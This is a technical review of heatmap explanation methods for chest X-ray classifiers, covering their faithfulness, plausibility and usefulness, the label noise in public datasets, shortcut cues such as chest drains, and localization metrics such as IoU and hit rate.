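# Faithfulness and usefulness of post-hoc explanations for chest X-ray classifiers

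## Chest X-ray classifiers and what an explanation of them should do

A chest X-ray classifier is a neural network that estimates, from a radiograph, the probability that each abnormality on a fixed list is present. A post-hoc explanation is an account of such an estimate that a separate procedure produces after training. It is usually a heatmap, a coloured overlay that scores each region of the radiograph for its influence on the prediction. Developers offer heatmaps as a way to check whether a classifier has detected the disease or something else in the image.

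### From radiograph to score

A chest radiograph projects everything between the X-ray tube and the detector onto one flat greyscale image. Air lets most of the rays through and appears dark, while the heart, bone and fluid stop more of them and appear pale. A pale area with a curved upper edge at the base of a lung suggests pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). An enlarged heart shadow suggests cardiomegaly. In a pneumothorax, air enters the space between the lung and the chest wall and the lung partly or wholly collapses, so the film shows the lung's edge as a fine line with featureless black beyond it. Visible abnormalities like these are called findings, and one film can show several.

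Software shrinks an X-ray, often a great deal, before it reaches the classifier. *CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) used images of 224 by 224 pixels, whereas a hospital original has roughly 2,000 by 3,000. The network turns these pixels into features over many layers, and its last layer adds up the features, using learned weights, to give one number per finding, called the logit, z. The logit can take any value, and the sigmoid function p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts it to a probability, so a logit of 0 gives 0.5 and a logit of 2 gives 0.88. Each finding has its own logit, so effusion and cardiomegaly can both score high on the same X-ray.

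Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a penalty. For the 14-finding version of CheXNet, the penalty is the sum of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] over the 14 findings, where y is the label of a finding (1 if present, 0 if absent) and p is the network's probability that it is present. The sum has no term for where on the X-ray the evidence lies, so a network is not penalized for reaching the right answer from the wrong part of the X-ray.

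Two network designs recur in this literature, DenseNet-121 and the vision transformer. DenseNet-121 is a convolutional network with 121 layers. It slides small filters over the image to produce feature maps, which are grids showing where each learned pattern occurs. Its layers are grouped into blocks, and each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block, which makes such a deep network easier to train. Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) compared it with three other convolutional designs in *CheXpert* and chose it. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, 16 pixels wide in the common ViT-B/16 version, and each patch can draw information from any other patch at every layer.

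DenseNet-121 and the transformer perform about equally well. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained both on the same data in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* and measured an average AUROC of 0.847 for DenseNet-121 and 0.837 for the transformer. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen film with the finding scores higher than a randomly chosen film without it, so DenseNet-121 ranks about 85 of every 100 such pairs correctly.

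AUROC measures only ranking. A yes-or-no answer requires a decision threshold, and thresholds transfer between hospitals much less well than rankings do. When Chapagai and colleagues tested their DenseNet-121 on films from Stanford, its AUROC for edema (fluid in the lung tissue) stayed above 0.82, but its sensitivity, the share of true cases it flagged, fell from 0.424 to 0.008. Even at the hospital that supplied the training data, only 36% of the network's positive calls agreed with the label. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, warn that AUROC hides this kind of failure, as well as the unequal harms of a missed pneumonia and an unnecessary antibiotic. The distance between a film's logit and the logit at the threshold is the margin, a simple measure of the model's confidence.

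### Where the labels come from

Training a classifier takes tens of thousands of labelled films, and few groups can pay radiologists to label that many. *ChestX-ray8* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2017) instead extracted labels from reports that radiologists at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had already written. The dataset first covered eight findings and was soon extended to fourteen, as ChestX-ray14. CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR also took their labels from reports. For *VinDr-CXR* (2020), radiologists labelled the films themselves and drew boxes around the abnormalities.

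| Dataset | Size | Origin | Labels | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | 112,120 frontal films | NIH Clinical Center, Maryland | Mined from reports; one radiologist's boxes on 983 films | Wang and colleagues |
| CheXpert | 224,316 films, 65,240 patients | Stanford Hospital, 2002–2017 | Mined from reports; radiologists' labels for 200 validation and 500 test studies | Irvin and colleagues |
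| MIMIC-CXR | 377,110 films, 227,835 studies | Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, Boston, 2011–2016 | Mined from reports with the CheXpert program | Rafferty and Rajan |
| VinDr-CXR | 18,000 frontal films (15,000 training, 3,000 test) | Two hospitals in Hanoi | Radiologists' labels and boxes | *VinDr-CXR* |

Five radiologists labeled the VinDr-CXR test set by consensus. *An Accurate and Explainable Deep Learning System Improves Interobserver Agreement* (2022), which describes a diagnostic system from the same project, reports that three radiologists independently read each development film.

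The mining programs look for phrases that name a finding, classify each mention as affirmed, denied or uncertain, and merge the mentions into one label. A simple negation rule matches the word "exclude" in "cannot exclude pneumothorax" and treats the phrase as a denial, so Irvin and colleagues added an earlier step that marks such phrases as uncertain. The labels can still be wrong. Rafferty and Rajan reproduce a MIMIC-CXR report that concludes "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia", for which the program recorded pneumonia as present.

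When a report is hedged, whoever trains the model must also decide how to handle the uncertain label. In CheXpert, 15,658 studies carry an uncertain label for pneumonia and only 4,576 a positive one. Irvin and colleagues compared several ways of handling such labels. Counting them all as positive rather than negative raised the AUROC for atelectasis (collapse of part of a lung) from 0.811 to 0.858, but lowered it for consolidation (lung filled with fluid or pus) from 0.932 to 0.899.

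Even a flawless text-mining program would inherit the gaps in the reports. Radiologists write for the doctor who ordered the film, so they leave out what that doctor already knows and sometimes write only that nothing has changed since last time. In *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019), the radiologist Oakden-Rayner looked at 50 films from each class of ChestX-ray14 and checked whether the labelled finding was visible. On a generous reading, 70% of the cardiomegaly labels and 74% of the effusion labels were correct, compared with 52% and 70% on a reading closer to clinical practice. Wang and colleagues had reported 100% and 93%, but they had scored their program against human annotations of reports from another collection, so much of the gap probably reflects what gets lost between film and report. Emphysema labels were the least accurate, at 14%, because most of those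 films showed subcutaneous emphysema, a different condition in which air is trapped under the skin.

Oakden-Rayner was a single reader and checked only positive labels, so his figures leave out the findings that the labels missed. *VisualCheXbert* (2021) examined the same discrepancy with more readers. One radiologist labelled the reports without seeing the films, and five others labelled the films by majority vote. The two sets of labels differed even though a person, rather than software, had labelled the reports.

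Noisy labels distort testing as well as training, since they can raise a model's score when it repeats their errors and lower it when it is right. Chapagai and colleagues tested their DenseNet-121 on ten shared findings. Its average AUROC was 0.829 against the mined labels of its home hospital and 0.893 against radiologists' labels in Hanoi. Chapagai and colleagues interpret the higher score as a sign of cleaner labels, which is plausible, though an easier mix of cases could also contribute.

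### How heatmaps came to accompany predictions

Heatmaps were first used on chest X-rays to locate disease with little annotation. Wang and colleagues had almost no bounding boxes to train on, so they estimated the rough position of disease from the internal activations of a network trained only on whole-image labels. They described the resulting location information as instructive and suggested it might help with tasks such as drafting reports.

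CheXNet put heatmaps to a second use, interpreting a model's predictions. Rajpurkar and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121 on ChestX-ray14 and compared it with four radiologists on 420 films. For pneumonia it reached an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity) of 0.435, against an average of 0.387 for the radiologists. They then presented class activation maps, a forerunner of Grad-CAM, as showing the areas that mattered most to each prediction. Their evidence was a set of example films captioned by a radiologist. One caption credits the model with identifying an enlarged heart, another with focusing on the right lower chest of a patient with an effusion. The paper reports no measurement of how often the maps were right or whether they reflected the network's computation.

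Many later studies follow this format. For instance, *Multi-Label Classification of Thoracic Diseases using Dense Convolutional Network on Chest Radiographs* (Bhusal and Panday, 2022) added Grad-CAM heatmaps to a DenseNet-121 "to build trust in decision-making". Such heatmaps are meant to help a reader notice when a model has used the wrong part of the X-ray.

Guidelines now ask for explanations too, but with more conditions. *FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir, Frangi and colleagues, 2025), a consensus of 117 experts from 50 countries published in the *BMJ*, makes explainability one of six principles for AI in healthcare. It says developers should first establish with users whether a tool needs explanations. It calls them critical for diagnosis but unnecessary for a step such as outlining an organ, and gives heatmaps as an example of an explanation suited to clinicians. Developers should then test the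 explanations, computationally for correctness and with users for the effect on confidence and clinical performance. The guideline "highly recommends" defining the need for explanations but gives testing them the weaker grade of "recommended", even for tools that are ready for patients.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness

An explanation can be tested for faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness, and a heatmap can pass one test and fail another. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model used. Researchers test it by altering the model or the image and checking whether the map and the score change as they should. Plausibility is the degree to which an explanation matches what a radiologist considers relevant, and the usual test compares the map with a radiologist's outline. Usefulness is the degree to which an explanation improves a decision. Testing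 it requires an experiment in which people do the same task with and without the explanation.

In *Evaluating Explainability*, Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinctions. They work at the US Food and Drug Administration, but the paper is not agency policy. They add consistency, meaning that the map should change little when the image changes slightly. They propose that a method pass tests of consistency, plausibility and faithfulness, in that order, before anyone uses clinicians' time to test its usefulness.

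Using plausibility as a first filter saves money, but it conflicts with an example from Lago and colleagues. They imagine a flawed classifier that tells sick patients from healthy ones by patient information printed in the background of the image. A heatmap that marks the printing would score low on plausibility and high on faithfulness, so the developer would discard the map that exposes the flaw. Lago and colleagues also advise evaluating plausibility and faithfulness independently, which is the safer reading of their framework.

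### A pneumothorax classifier that relies on a chest drain

Doctors often treat a pneumothorax by putting a tube called a chest drain through the chest wall to let the air out. The drain appears on the next film as a pale line. In the films Oakden-Rayner reviewed, 80% of the true pneumothorax cases had a drain, and often he could see no other sign of the condition, probably because the treatment had worked. A drain predicts the label very well in such data. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, lists chest drains among the shortcuts that chest X-ray models have exploited.

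Suppose a classifier for collapsed lung starts from a logit of −2, adds 3 if a drain is visible and adds 0.5 if the edge of a collapsed lung is visible (the numbers are invented). A film showing both gets a logit of 1.5, a probability of 0.82, which looks like a success. A patient whose lung has re-expanded but who still has the drain gets 0.73, a false alarm. The probability is only 0.18 when the lung has collapsed and no drain has been placed yet, so the classifier misses the patient who most needs to be flagged.

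Now take the film with both signs and ask for a heatmap. On this film the drain contributes six times as much to the logit as the lung edge does, so a faithful map marks the drain. To a radiologist that looks wrong, because a drain is a treatment and not a sign of disease. An unfaithful method, such as one that responds to strong contrasts whatever the network has learned, may light up the lung edge, and the radiologist will approve. If the classifier relied on the lung edge instead, the same two maps would change places:

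| | Map marks the drain (looks wrong) | Map marks the lung edge (looks right) |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier relies on the drain** | Faithful | Unfaithful |
| **Classifier relies on the lung edge** | Unfaithful | Faithful |

Someone reading the film can see whether a map is plausible (the column) but not whether it is faithful (the row). The review for radiologists describes the plausible but unfaithful map as the more worrying mismatch, because nobody can distinguish it from a sound one by eye.

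One published CheXNet example is a class activation map for a patient with a right-sided pneumothorax and a chest tube. The caption states that the model "detects the abnormal lung" to make its prediction, which is an inference from where the map is highlighted. But a chest tube is normally on the same side as the collapsed lung, and class activation maps are coarse, so highlighting on that side would be consistent with the model using either the lung or the tube.

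A map that looks wrong is just as hard to interpret. When the colour falls outside the area that a radiologist would outline, the classifier may have used the wrong evidence and the method shown this correctly, or the classifier may have used the right evidence and the method put the colour in the wrong place. The first problem calls for a better classifier and the second for a better explanation method, but a reader cannot tell from the map alone which is needed.

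## How the heatmaps are computed

Heatmap methods calculate different things, so they can mislead in different ways. Some measure how steeply the classifier's score for a finding changes with each pixel. Others pass the score backwards through the layers, add up feature maps from late layers, or cover parts of the film and record how the score changes. In the formulas below, x is the film, xᵢ is one of its pixels and z is the logit of the finding.

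### Plain gradients and SmoothGrad

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear model, z = w·x + b, where the size of each weight wᵢ gives the importance of pixel i. A deep network is not linear, but very close to a particular film it behaves almost as if it were, with the gradient ∂z/∂xᵢ in the role of the weight. The heatmap is the size of that gradient:

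Mᵢ = |∂z/∂xᵢ|

Backpropagation, the procedure that computes derivatives during training, delivers the whole map in one pass.

A gradient heatmap measures how much the classifier's score would change if a pixel became very slightly brighter or darker. It can miss an important feature. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although x is the only reason the output is 1. Similarly, a classifier's score for a large effusion could stop rising once the lung base is white enough, and the heatmap could then miss the effusion.

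Taking the absolute value also discards the sign. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found that this made the pictures clearer for everyday photographs, where a ball may be darker or lighter than its background, but that the sign is informative when the object always has the same colour. Many chest findings have a consistent shade, such as fluid, which is pale, and free air, which is dark.

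Gradient maps also look speckled. Smilkov and colleagues suggest that the derivatives fluctuate sharply between images that a person could not tell apart. SmoothGrad therefore adds random noise to the image n times and averages the resulting maps:

M̂(x) = (1/n) Σ M(x + noise)

*SmoothGrad* (2017) averages the heatmaps from many noisy copies of an image. In its visual comparisons, noise of 10% to 20% of the image's brightness range worked best, and using more than 50 copies made little difference. Those settings were chosen using photographs. On a radiograph, the step in brightness at the edge of a collapsed lung may be smaller than the noise, in which case the heatmap is averaged over copies where the edge is barely visible. *AdaptGrad* (2024) points out that some noisy pixels also fall outside the valid brightness range, which adds noise to the heatmap. Black pixels are affected most because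 half of their noisy values fall below the valid range, and radiographs contain a lot of black.

Smoothing may remove something real, too. Smilkov and colleagues accept that the scattered pixels might truly be central to the network's decision.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients to get past the flat stretch. The method starts from a baseline image x′, usually black, blends it step by step into the film, and collects the gradient along the way:

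IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂z(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example above, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the average slope is 0.5. Multiplying this by 2, the difference between the input and the baseline, gives the input a credit of 1, which is the whole change in the output.

Integrated gradients satisfies completeness, which means that the pixel values add up to z(x) − z(x′), the difference between the model's outputs for the X-ray and the baseline image. This gives a useful check on the arithmetic. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the right total, and they advise adding steps if it is further off. But the check covers only the total, so it would not detect a method that moved all the credit from a chest drain to the edge of the lung.

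Sundararajan and colleagues also proved that only the straight path from baseline to image always gives equal credit to two inputs with equal values and interchangeable roles. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that such proofs fix the class of methods and the path in advance. The user must still choose the baseline, and on a radiograph that choice matters a lot.

In integrated gradients, a pixel that equals the baseline gets zero attribution because the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a black ball on a white background, which can never be highlighted if black pixels have the value zero. The air in a pneumothorax is nearly black, so a black baseline almost erases it from the heatmap, while a white drain or metal marker gets the largest multiplier on the film. A white baseline reverses the bias. Sundararajan and colleagues want the baseline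 to convey a complete absence of signal, but a black image does not represent a chest without disease. A normal film comes closer, though the heatmap will then also attribute part of the prediction to differences in build and posture between the two patients.

Sometimes the baseline is not the colour the user intended. Chest X-ray classifiers often start from networks trained on photographs, and Chapagai and colleagues followed common practice by copying the grey film into three colour channels and normalizing each with the averages for photographs. After normalization, zero means a mid-grey, between 0.4 and 0.5 on a scale from black (0) to white (1). A baseline of zeros entered after normalization therefore removes mid-grey tissue from the map instead of black air.

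### Guided backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT

Most convolutional networks apply the ReLU function, max(0, t), between layers to replace negative values with zero. Ordinary backpropagation passes a gradient back through a ReLU only if the ReLU's input was positive. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) introduced guided backpropagation, which also requires the gradient itself to be positive and otherwise replaces it with zero.

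Guided backpropagation produces sharp heatmaps, but the sharpness comes largely from the film. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) proved that in a three-layer network with random weights and enough filters, guided backpropagation approximately reproduces the input image, whichever class the user selects. The plain gradient of the same network is random noise, as expected from an untrained network. In a trained network, guided backpropagation filtered out some of the background, but the heatmap stayed almost the same when Nie and colleagues switched to another class. On a chest film, this means the heatmap shows sharp ribs, vessels and heart borders, possibly much the same ones for effusion as for cardiomegaly. A radiologist could easily take this anatomical detail as a sign that the explanation is precise.

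Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the score as a quantity to share out. It begins with z at the output and works back one layer at a time, and each unit j divides its relevance Rⱼ among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ] Rⱼ

Here aᵢ is the activation of input i and wᵢⱼ its weight. If two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to a unit with relevance 2, they receive 1.5 and 0.5. If they contributed 3 and −2.9, the denominator is only 0.1 and they receive 60 and −58. Software therefore adds a small constant to the denominator, which makes the values less extreme but loses some relevance during propagation. Under this basic rule, a pixel whose value is zero gets no relevance, so LRP can miss dark findings, as integrated gradients can.

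DeepLIFT compares the film with a reference image. It replaces the slope used in backpropagation with the change in a unit's output divided by the change in its input between the reference and the film. For the function that flattens at 1, that ratio is 1/2, and multiplying it by the input difference of 2 gives the correct credit of 1. Choosing the reference raises the same difficulty as choosing the baseline in integrated gradients.

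Sundararajan and colleagues raise a different objection to LRP and DeepLIFT. Both methods replace derivatives with finite steps, but the chain rule, which lets backpropagation combine derivatives from layer to layer, does not generally hold for finite steps. As a result, two networks that give identical scores for every possible film can get different maps. If the maps of two chest X-ray classifiers differ, the difference may therefore come from how the networks are built rather than from the evidence they use.

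### Class activation maps and Grad-CAM

DenseNet-121 and similar networks end in two simple steps. The last convolutional layers produce K feature maps, A₁ to A_K, each with H × W cells. Global average pooling replaces each feature map with its mean, and a linear layer adds up the means with weights wₖ and a bias b:

z = b + Σₖ wₖ × (1/HW) Σᵤ,ᵥ Aₖ(u,v)

A class activation map uses the same weights but skips the averaging, so that each cell keeps its own total:

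M(u,v) = Σₖ wₖAₖ(u,v)

Adding up M over all cells and comparing the result with the formula for z gives

Σᵤ,ᵥ M(u,v) = HW(z − b)

For example, suppose a network has two 2 × 2 feature maps, [[4, 0], [0, 0]] with weight 1 and [[0, 2], [2, 0]] with weight 0.5, and a bias b of −1. Both feature maps have a mean of 1, so the class score is z = 1 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.5. The class activation map is [[4, 1], [1, 0]]. Its cells sum to 6, which equals HW(z − b) = 4 × 1.5.

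The map therefore shows how the score, minus the bias, is distributed across the film. It cannot independently check the score, because both come from the same features and weights. If the network has learned to treat a chest drain as evidence of pneumothorax, the drain raises both the score and the map values, so a confident false positive will also have a strong map. Chapagai and colleagues make this argument about their own DenseNet-121, but note that the map still adds information about location, since two films with the same score can have their evidence in different places.

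Class activation maps require this particular ending. Grad-CAM, by Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removes that restriction by using gradients to obtain the weights:

αₖ = (1/HW) Σᵤ,ᵥ ∂z/∂Aₖ(u,v)

L(u,v) = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ(u,v))

In a network that ends in average pooling and a linear layer, the gradient is wₖ/HW in every cell. Grad-CAM then equals the positive part of the class activation map divided by HW, so for DenseNet-121 the two heatmaps look the same except in the negative cells. HiResCAM, a variant that *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) describes, multiplies each activation by its own gradient instead of an average. In this case it gives the same result as Grad-CAM, because the gradients within a channel are all equal.

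Selvaraju and colleagues dropped the negative cells because these probably belong to other categories in the image, and found that keeping them made localization worse. But a classifier also needs evidence against a finding. Suppose the small network above had a third feature map, [[0, 0], [0, 8]], with weight −1. The class activation map would become [[4, 1], [1, −8]], and the logit would fall from 0.5 to −1.5 and the probability from 0.62 to 0.18, but the Grad-CAM heatmap would stay the same because the −8 is dropped.

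Display software usually rescales each heatmap separately, giving its lowest value the coldest colour and its highest the warmest. A film with hardly any evidence for pneumothorax can therefore have as bright a red spot as a film with a lot of evidence.

### Why the maps are so coarse

The network shrinks the image as it processes it. Chapagai and colleagues used films of 320 by 320 pixels, and their DenseNet-121 reduced each one to feature maps of 10 by 10 cells, so each cell represents 32 by 32 pixels. On a detector of 35 by 43 centimetres, a common size for chest films, a cell covers about 3.5 by 4.3 centimetres. The line that marks the edge of a collapsed lung is far thinner than that, and a small nodule fits inside one cell. A cell can easily contain both the lung edge and part of a drain, and a reader cannot separate the two on the heatmap.

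Software enlarges the 10 by 10 grid by interpolation, which hides its coarseness by turning the squares into smooth blobs. The outline of a blob does not show the outline of the disease. Because the network applies many layers of filters, each cell's value also depends on an area much larger than the pixels beneath it. A cell over the lung base may therefore be warm partly because of something elsewhere in the image.

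Using an earlier layer would give smaller cells, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that it made the maps much worse at distinguishing between classes. They proposed multiplying the enlarged Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation picture. The product, Guided Grad-CAM, looks sharp and class-specific. But much of the fine detail inside the highlighted area probably just reproduces the X-ray, given what Nie and colleagues proved.

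### Occlusion, RISE, LIME and SHAP

Heatmap methods can treat the classifier as a black box, altering the X-ray and recording the new score. The oldest of these methods is occlusion, which appears in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). A program slides a grey or black square over the image and marks each position on the heatmap by how far the score falls when the square is there. A 320 × 320-pixel image requires 361 runs of the classifier if the square is 32 pixels wide and moves 16 pixels at a time.

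Occlusion assumes that covering part of the film with a square is equivalent to imaging the same patient without whatever lay under it. This is doubtful on a radiograph, where a grey square over dark lung looks rather like a consolidation, and a black square at the lung base hides fluid and adds something resembling air. Occlusion can also miss duplicate evidence. If there is fluid on both sides of the chest and either side is enough for a high score, covering one side at a time barely lowers the score, so both sides look unimportant on the map.

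RISE covers many places at once. It generates thousands of random masks m, each of which leaves some pixels visible (1) and hides others (0), and calculates

Mᵢ = [1/(N × E[m])] Σⱼ f(x ⊙ mⱼ) × mⱼ(i)

where N is the number of masks, E[m] the average share of pixels left visible, f the model's output and x ⊙ mⱼ the masked film. In words, the value of a pixel is roughly the average score over the masked films in which it was visible. Random masks can reveal combinations that a single square misses, but the average is an estimate, and for a faint finding the real differences between pixels may be no larger than the sampling error. Stretching the colours then makes the error visible as a pattern.

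LIME first divides the image into superpixels, patches of adjoining pixels with similar brightness. It hides random sets of patches and fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's score from those that remain, assuming that their effects add up. Each patch's coefficient determines its colour in the heatmap. Chapagai and colleagues used 1,000 altered images per explanation. Bhati, Neha and Amiruzzaman (2024), in *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Techniques*, cite an application of LIME to congestive heart failure on chest X-rays. On low-contrast films, a finding that differs only slightly from its surroundings may end up in the same patch as normal tissue, and LIME then gives both the same colour.

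SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory. A region's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that region is revealed, taken over every possible order of revealing the film's regions one by one. These values satisfy completeness too. Sundararajan and colleagues compare them with integrated gradients for the function min(x₁, x₂), going from (0, 0) to (1, 3). The output rises by 1. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, the smaller input, because it limits the result, while the Shapley value gives each input half. They consider the choice between the two answers somewhat subjective. For a classifier that reports heart failure only when two signs appear together, the two methods could produce different maps that are each correct by their own method's definition.

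There are far too many orders to try them all, so software approximates the result. Chapagai and colleagues used a version that averages gradients along paths from other patients' films, with 50 random NIH films as the background and 100 samples per explanation. This avoids the black baseline, but the map then depends on which films are in the background. When the film comes from Hanoi and the background from Maryland, the map may partly reflect differences in how the two hospitals frame and expose the chest.

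### XRAI

XRAI uses pixel scores to build a heatmap from regions of the image. It computes the scores with integrated gradients from both a black and a white baseline, so that dark and bright pixels can both receive nonzero scores. It divides the image into overlapping segments of several sizes that follow edges in brightness, then builds the map by repeatedly adding the segment with the highest total score per unit area.

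Because XRAI highlights whole segments of the image, it suits findings that fill a region, such as a large effusion or a lobe with pneumonia. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) tested eight methods on chest X-rays and found that XRAI located abnormalities best. However, its neat outlines come from the segmentation. A segment may follow the border of the heart whether or not the classifier used that border, and a faint lung edge may not produce a segment.

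### Vision transformers

A vision transformer represents each patch of the film by a token, a list of 768 numbers in ViT-B/16. An additional class token collects information from the patches through attention, a set of weights that determines how much each token takes from every other. In the standard design only the class token goes on to the final linear layer. This breaks Grad-CAM in several places:

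- After the last layer, the patch tokens no longer affect the score, so their gradient is zero and the map is blank. The user has to take tokens from an earlier point.
- In DenseNet-121, averaging the gradient over the cells loses nothing because it is the same everywhere. In a transformer it differs from token to token, and the average throws those differences away.
- By the late layers, attention has mixed information from the whole film into every token. The token for the right lung base may carry evidence from the left.

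*Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that one ViT-B/16 can produce well over 100 plausible Grad-CAM maps for the same image, depending on the layer, type of feature and weighting. Some are almost inverted versions of others. Of the 175 papers audited, 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks, and just 26 justified their adaptation of Grad-CAM or cited earlier work that had applied it to transformers. A figure labelled "Grad-CAM" in a paper about a transformer may therefore show any of these maps, possibly one chosen because it looked best.

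Attention-based methods use the transformer's own weights. The simplest shows how much the class token attends to each patch in the last layer, but by then the patches have already exchanged information. Attention rollout follows the exchange through all the layers:

R_L = ½(A_L + I)R_{L−1}, starting from R₀ = I

A_L is the table of attention weights in layer L, averaged over the parallel attention heads, and the identity matrix I represents what each token keeps of itself. In an example with two patches and two layers, the class token in the second layer gives 0.6 of its attention to patch 1 and 0.4 to patch 2, so last-layer attention favours patch 1. In the first layer, however, patch 1 attends only to patch 2, while patch 2 and the class token attend only to themselves. Rollout therefore gives 0.15 to patch 1 and 0.35 to patch 2, where most of the information originated.

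Rollout is seriously limited for chest X-rays because the attention weights do not depend on the finding being explained, so one film gets the same map for effusion, pneumothorax and cardiomegaly. It also ignores all of the model's processing other than attention. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* describes it as empirically motivated, without a theoretical justification. Later methods make the map specific to a finding by weighting attention by the gradient of that finding's score. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) describes one that discards negative contributions and averages the rest over the attention heads. AttnLRP extends layer-wise relevance propagation to transformers, with separate rules for dividing relevance between the attention weights and the content they carry.

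In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) compared 13 methods on eight networks with 1,000 everyday photographs. The hit rate below is the share of photographs in which the map's highest point fell inside a box around the object. A random point scored 0.61. Instability measures how much the map changes when the image changes slightly, so lower is better.

| Method | Hit rate, ResNet-50 (convolutional) | Hit rate, ViT-B/16 | Instability, ResNet-50 | Instability, ViT-B/16 |
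|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 2.69 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 1.11 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 1.94 |
| Occlusion | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| RISE | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| LIME | 0.94 | 0.87 | 1.31 | 1.68 |
| Attention rollout | – | 0.64 | – | 0.09 |
| AttnLRP | – | 0.83 | – | 0.93 |

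On ViT-B/16, Grad-CAM still located the object better than either attention-based method, but its maps became about seven times less stable. Rollout was very stable but hardly better than a random point at locating the object. On EfficientViT-B2, a transformer with a different form of attention, Grad-CAM's hit rate dropped to 0.55. A large object in the middle of a photograph is easy to locate, however, and Grad-CAM has done worse in other tests. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) reports a test on a small transformer that deletes the areas a map marks as important and tracks the remaining score, where lower is better. Rollout scored 0.221. Grad-CAM scored 0.492, no better than the 0.480 from deleting areas at random.

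Chapagai and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to the tokens that enter the last attention layer of their ViT-B/16, which they ran on chest films. With 16-pixel patches, the map had 20 by 20 cells, four times as many as the DenseNet-121 map. The finer grid did not help, because the colour was spread almost evenly. For flagged findings, the chest typically received 0.98 to 1.21 times the share of colour it would have received from a uniform spread over the film, compared with 1.55 to 1.67 times for DenseNet-121. They tested only one of the many possible Grad-CAM variants and no attention-based method, so it is unknown how well the alternatives would do on the same films.

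## Comparing heatmaps with radiologists' outlines

To test whether a heatmap is plausible, researchers usually compare it with a radiologist's outline using intersection over union (IoU) or hit rate. IoU measures how much the two regions overlap, while hit rate is the share of heatmaps whose highest point falls inside the outline.

### IoU, hit rate and the threshold

If A is the region that the heatmap highlights and B is the radiologist's outline, then

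IoU = area of (A ∩ B) / area of (A ∪ B)

IoU is 0 if the regions do not overlap and 1 if they coincide. If a nodule of 40 by 40 pixels lies entirely inside a square of 96 by 96 pixels highlighted by the heatmap, the regions share 1,600 pixels and together cover 9,216, so the IoU is about 0.17. The same heatmap can still score a hit, because a hit only requires its highest point to fall on the nodule.

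The low IoU here comes mostly from the coarse grid. On a film 1,024 pixels wide, the square is slightly smaller than one cell of a 10 by 10 Grad-CAM map, so even a map centred perfectly on the nodule could hardly do better. More generally, a region ρ times as large as the outline cannot have an IoU above 1/ρ, wherever it is placed.

IoU also requires a threshold, because a heatmap has a value at every pixel and someone must decide which values count as highlighted. Otsu's method makes that choice automatically. It tries each possible threshold t and keeps the one that best separates the pixels into a dim group and a bright group, by maximizing

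σ²(t) = w₀w₁(μ₁ − μ₀)²

where w₀ and w₁ are the shares of pixels below and above t, and μ₀ and μ₁ are the average values of the two groups. Take a map of ten pixels, six with value 0, two with 0.4 and two with 1. A threshold between 0 and 0.4 gives 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.7² = 0.118, and a threshold between 0.4 and 1 gives 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.9² = 0.130. Otsu's method therefore highlights only the two brightest pixels. After the usual rescaling, even a film with almost no evidence for a finding gets a highlighted region.

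The threshold can greatly change the result. In *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, Qiu (2026) turned class activation maps into boxes and compared them with the 984 boxes that a radiologist drew for ChestX-ray14. With the threshold at half of each map's range, the typical box was 5.9 times as large as the radiologist's. About 53% of the boxes reached an IoU of 0.1, and 14% reached 0.5. Raising the threshold to 0.7 on the same maps increased the share reaching 0.1 to 59% but halved the share reaching 0.5, to 7%.

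### What a map would score by chance

A map can also hit its target by chance, and this happens more often with larger targets. A random point on a 1,024 by 1,024 film lands on the 40-pixel nodule about 0.15% of the time. If an enlarged heart covers a fifth of the film, a random point lands on it 20% of the time. A 30% hit rate would therefore be impressive for nodules but poor for cardiomegaly.

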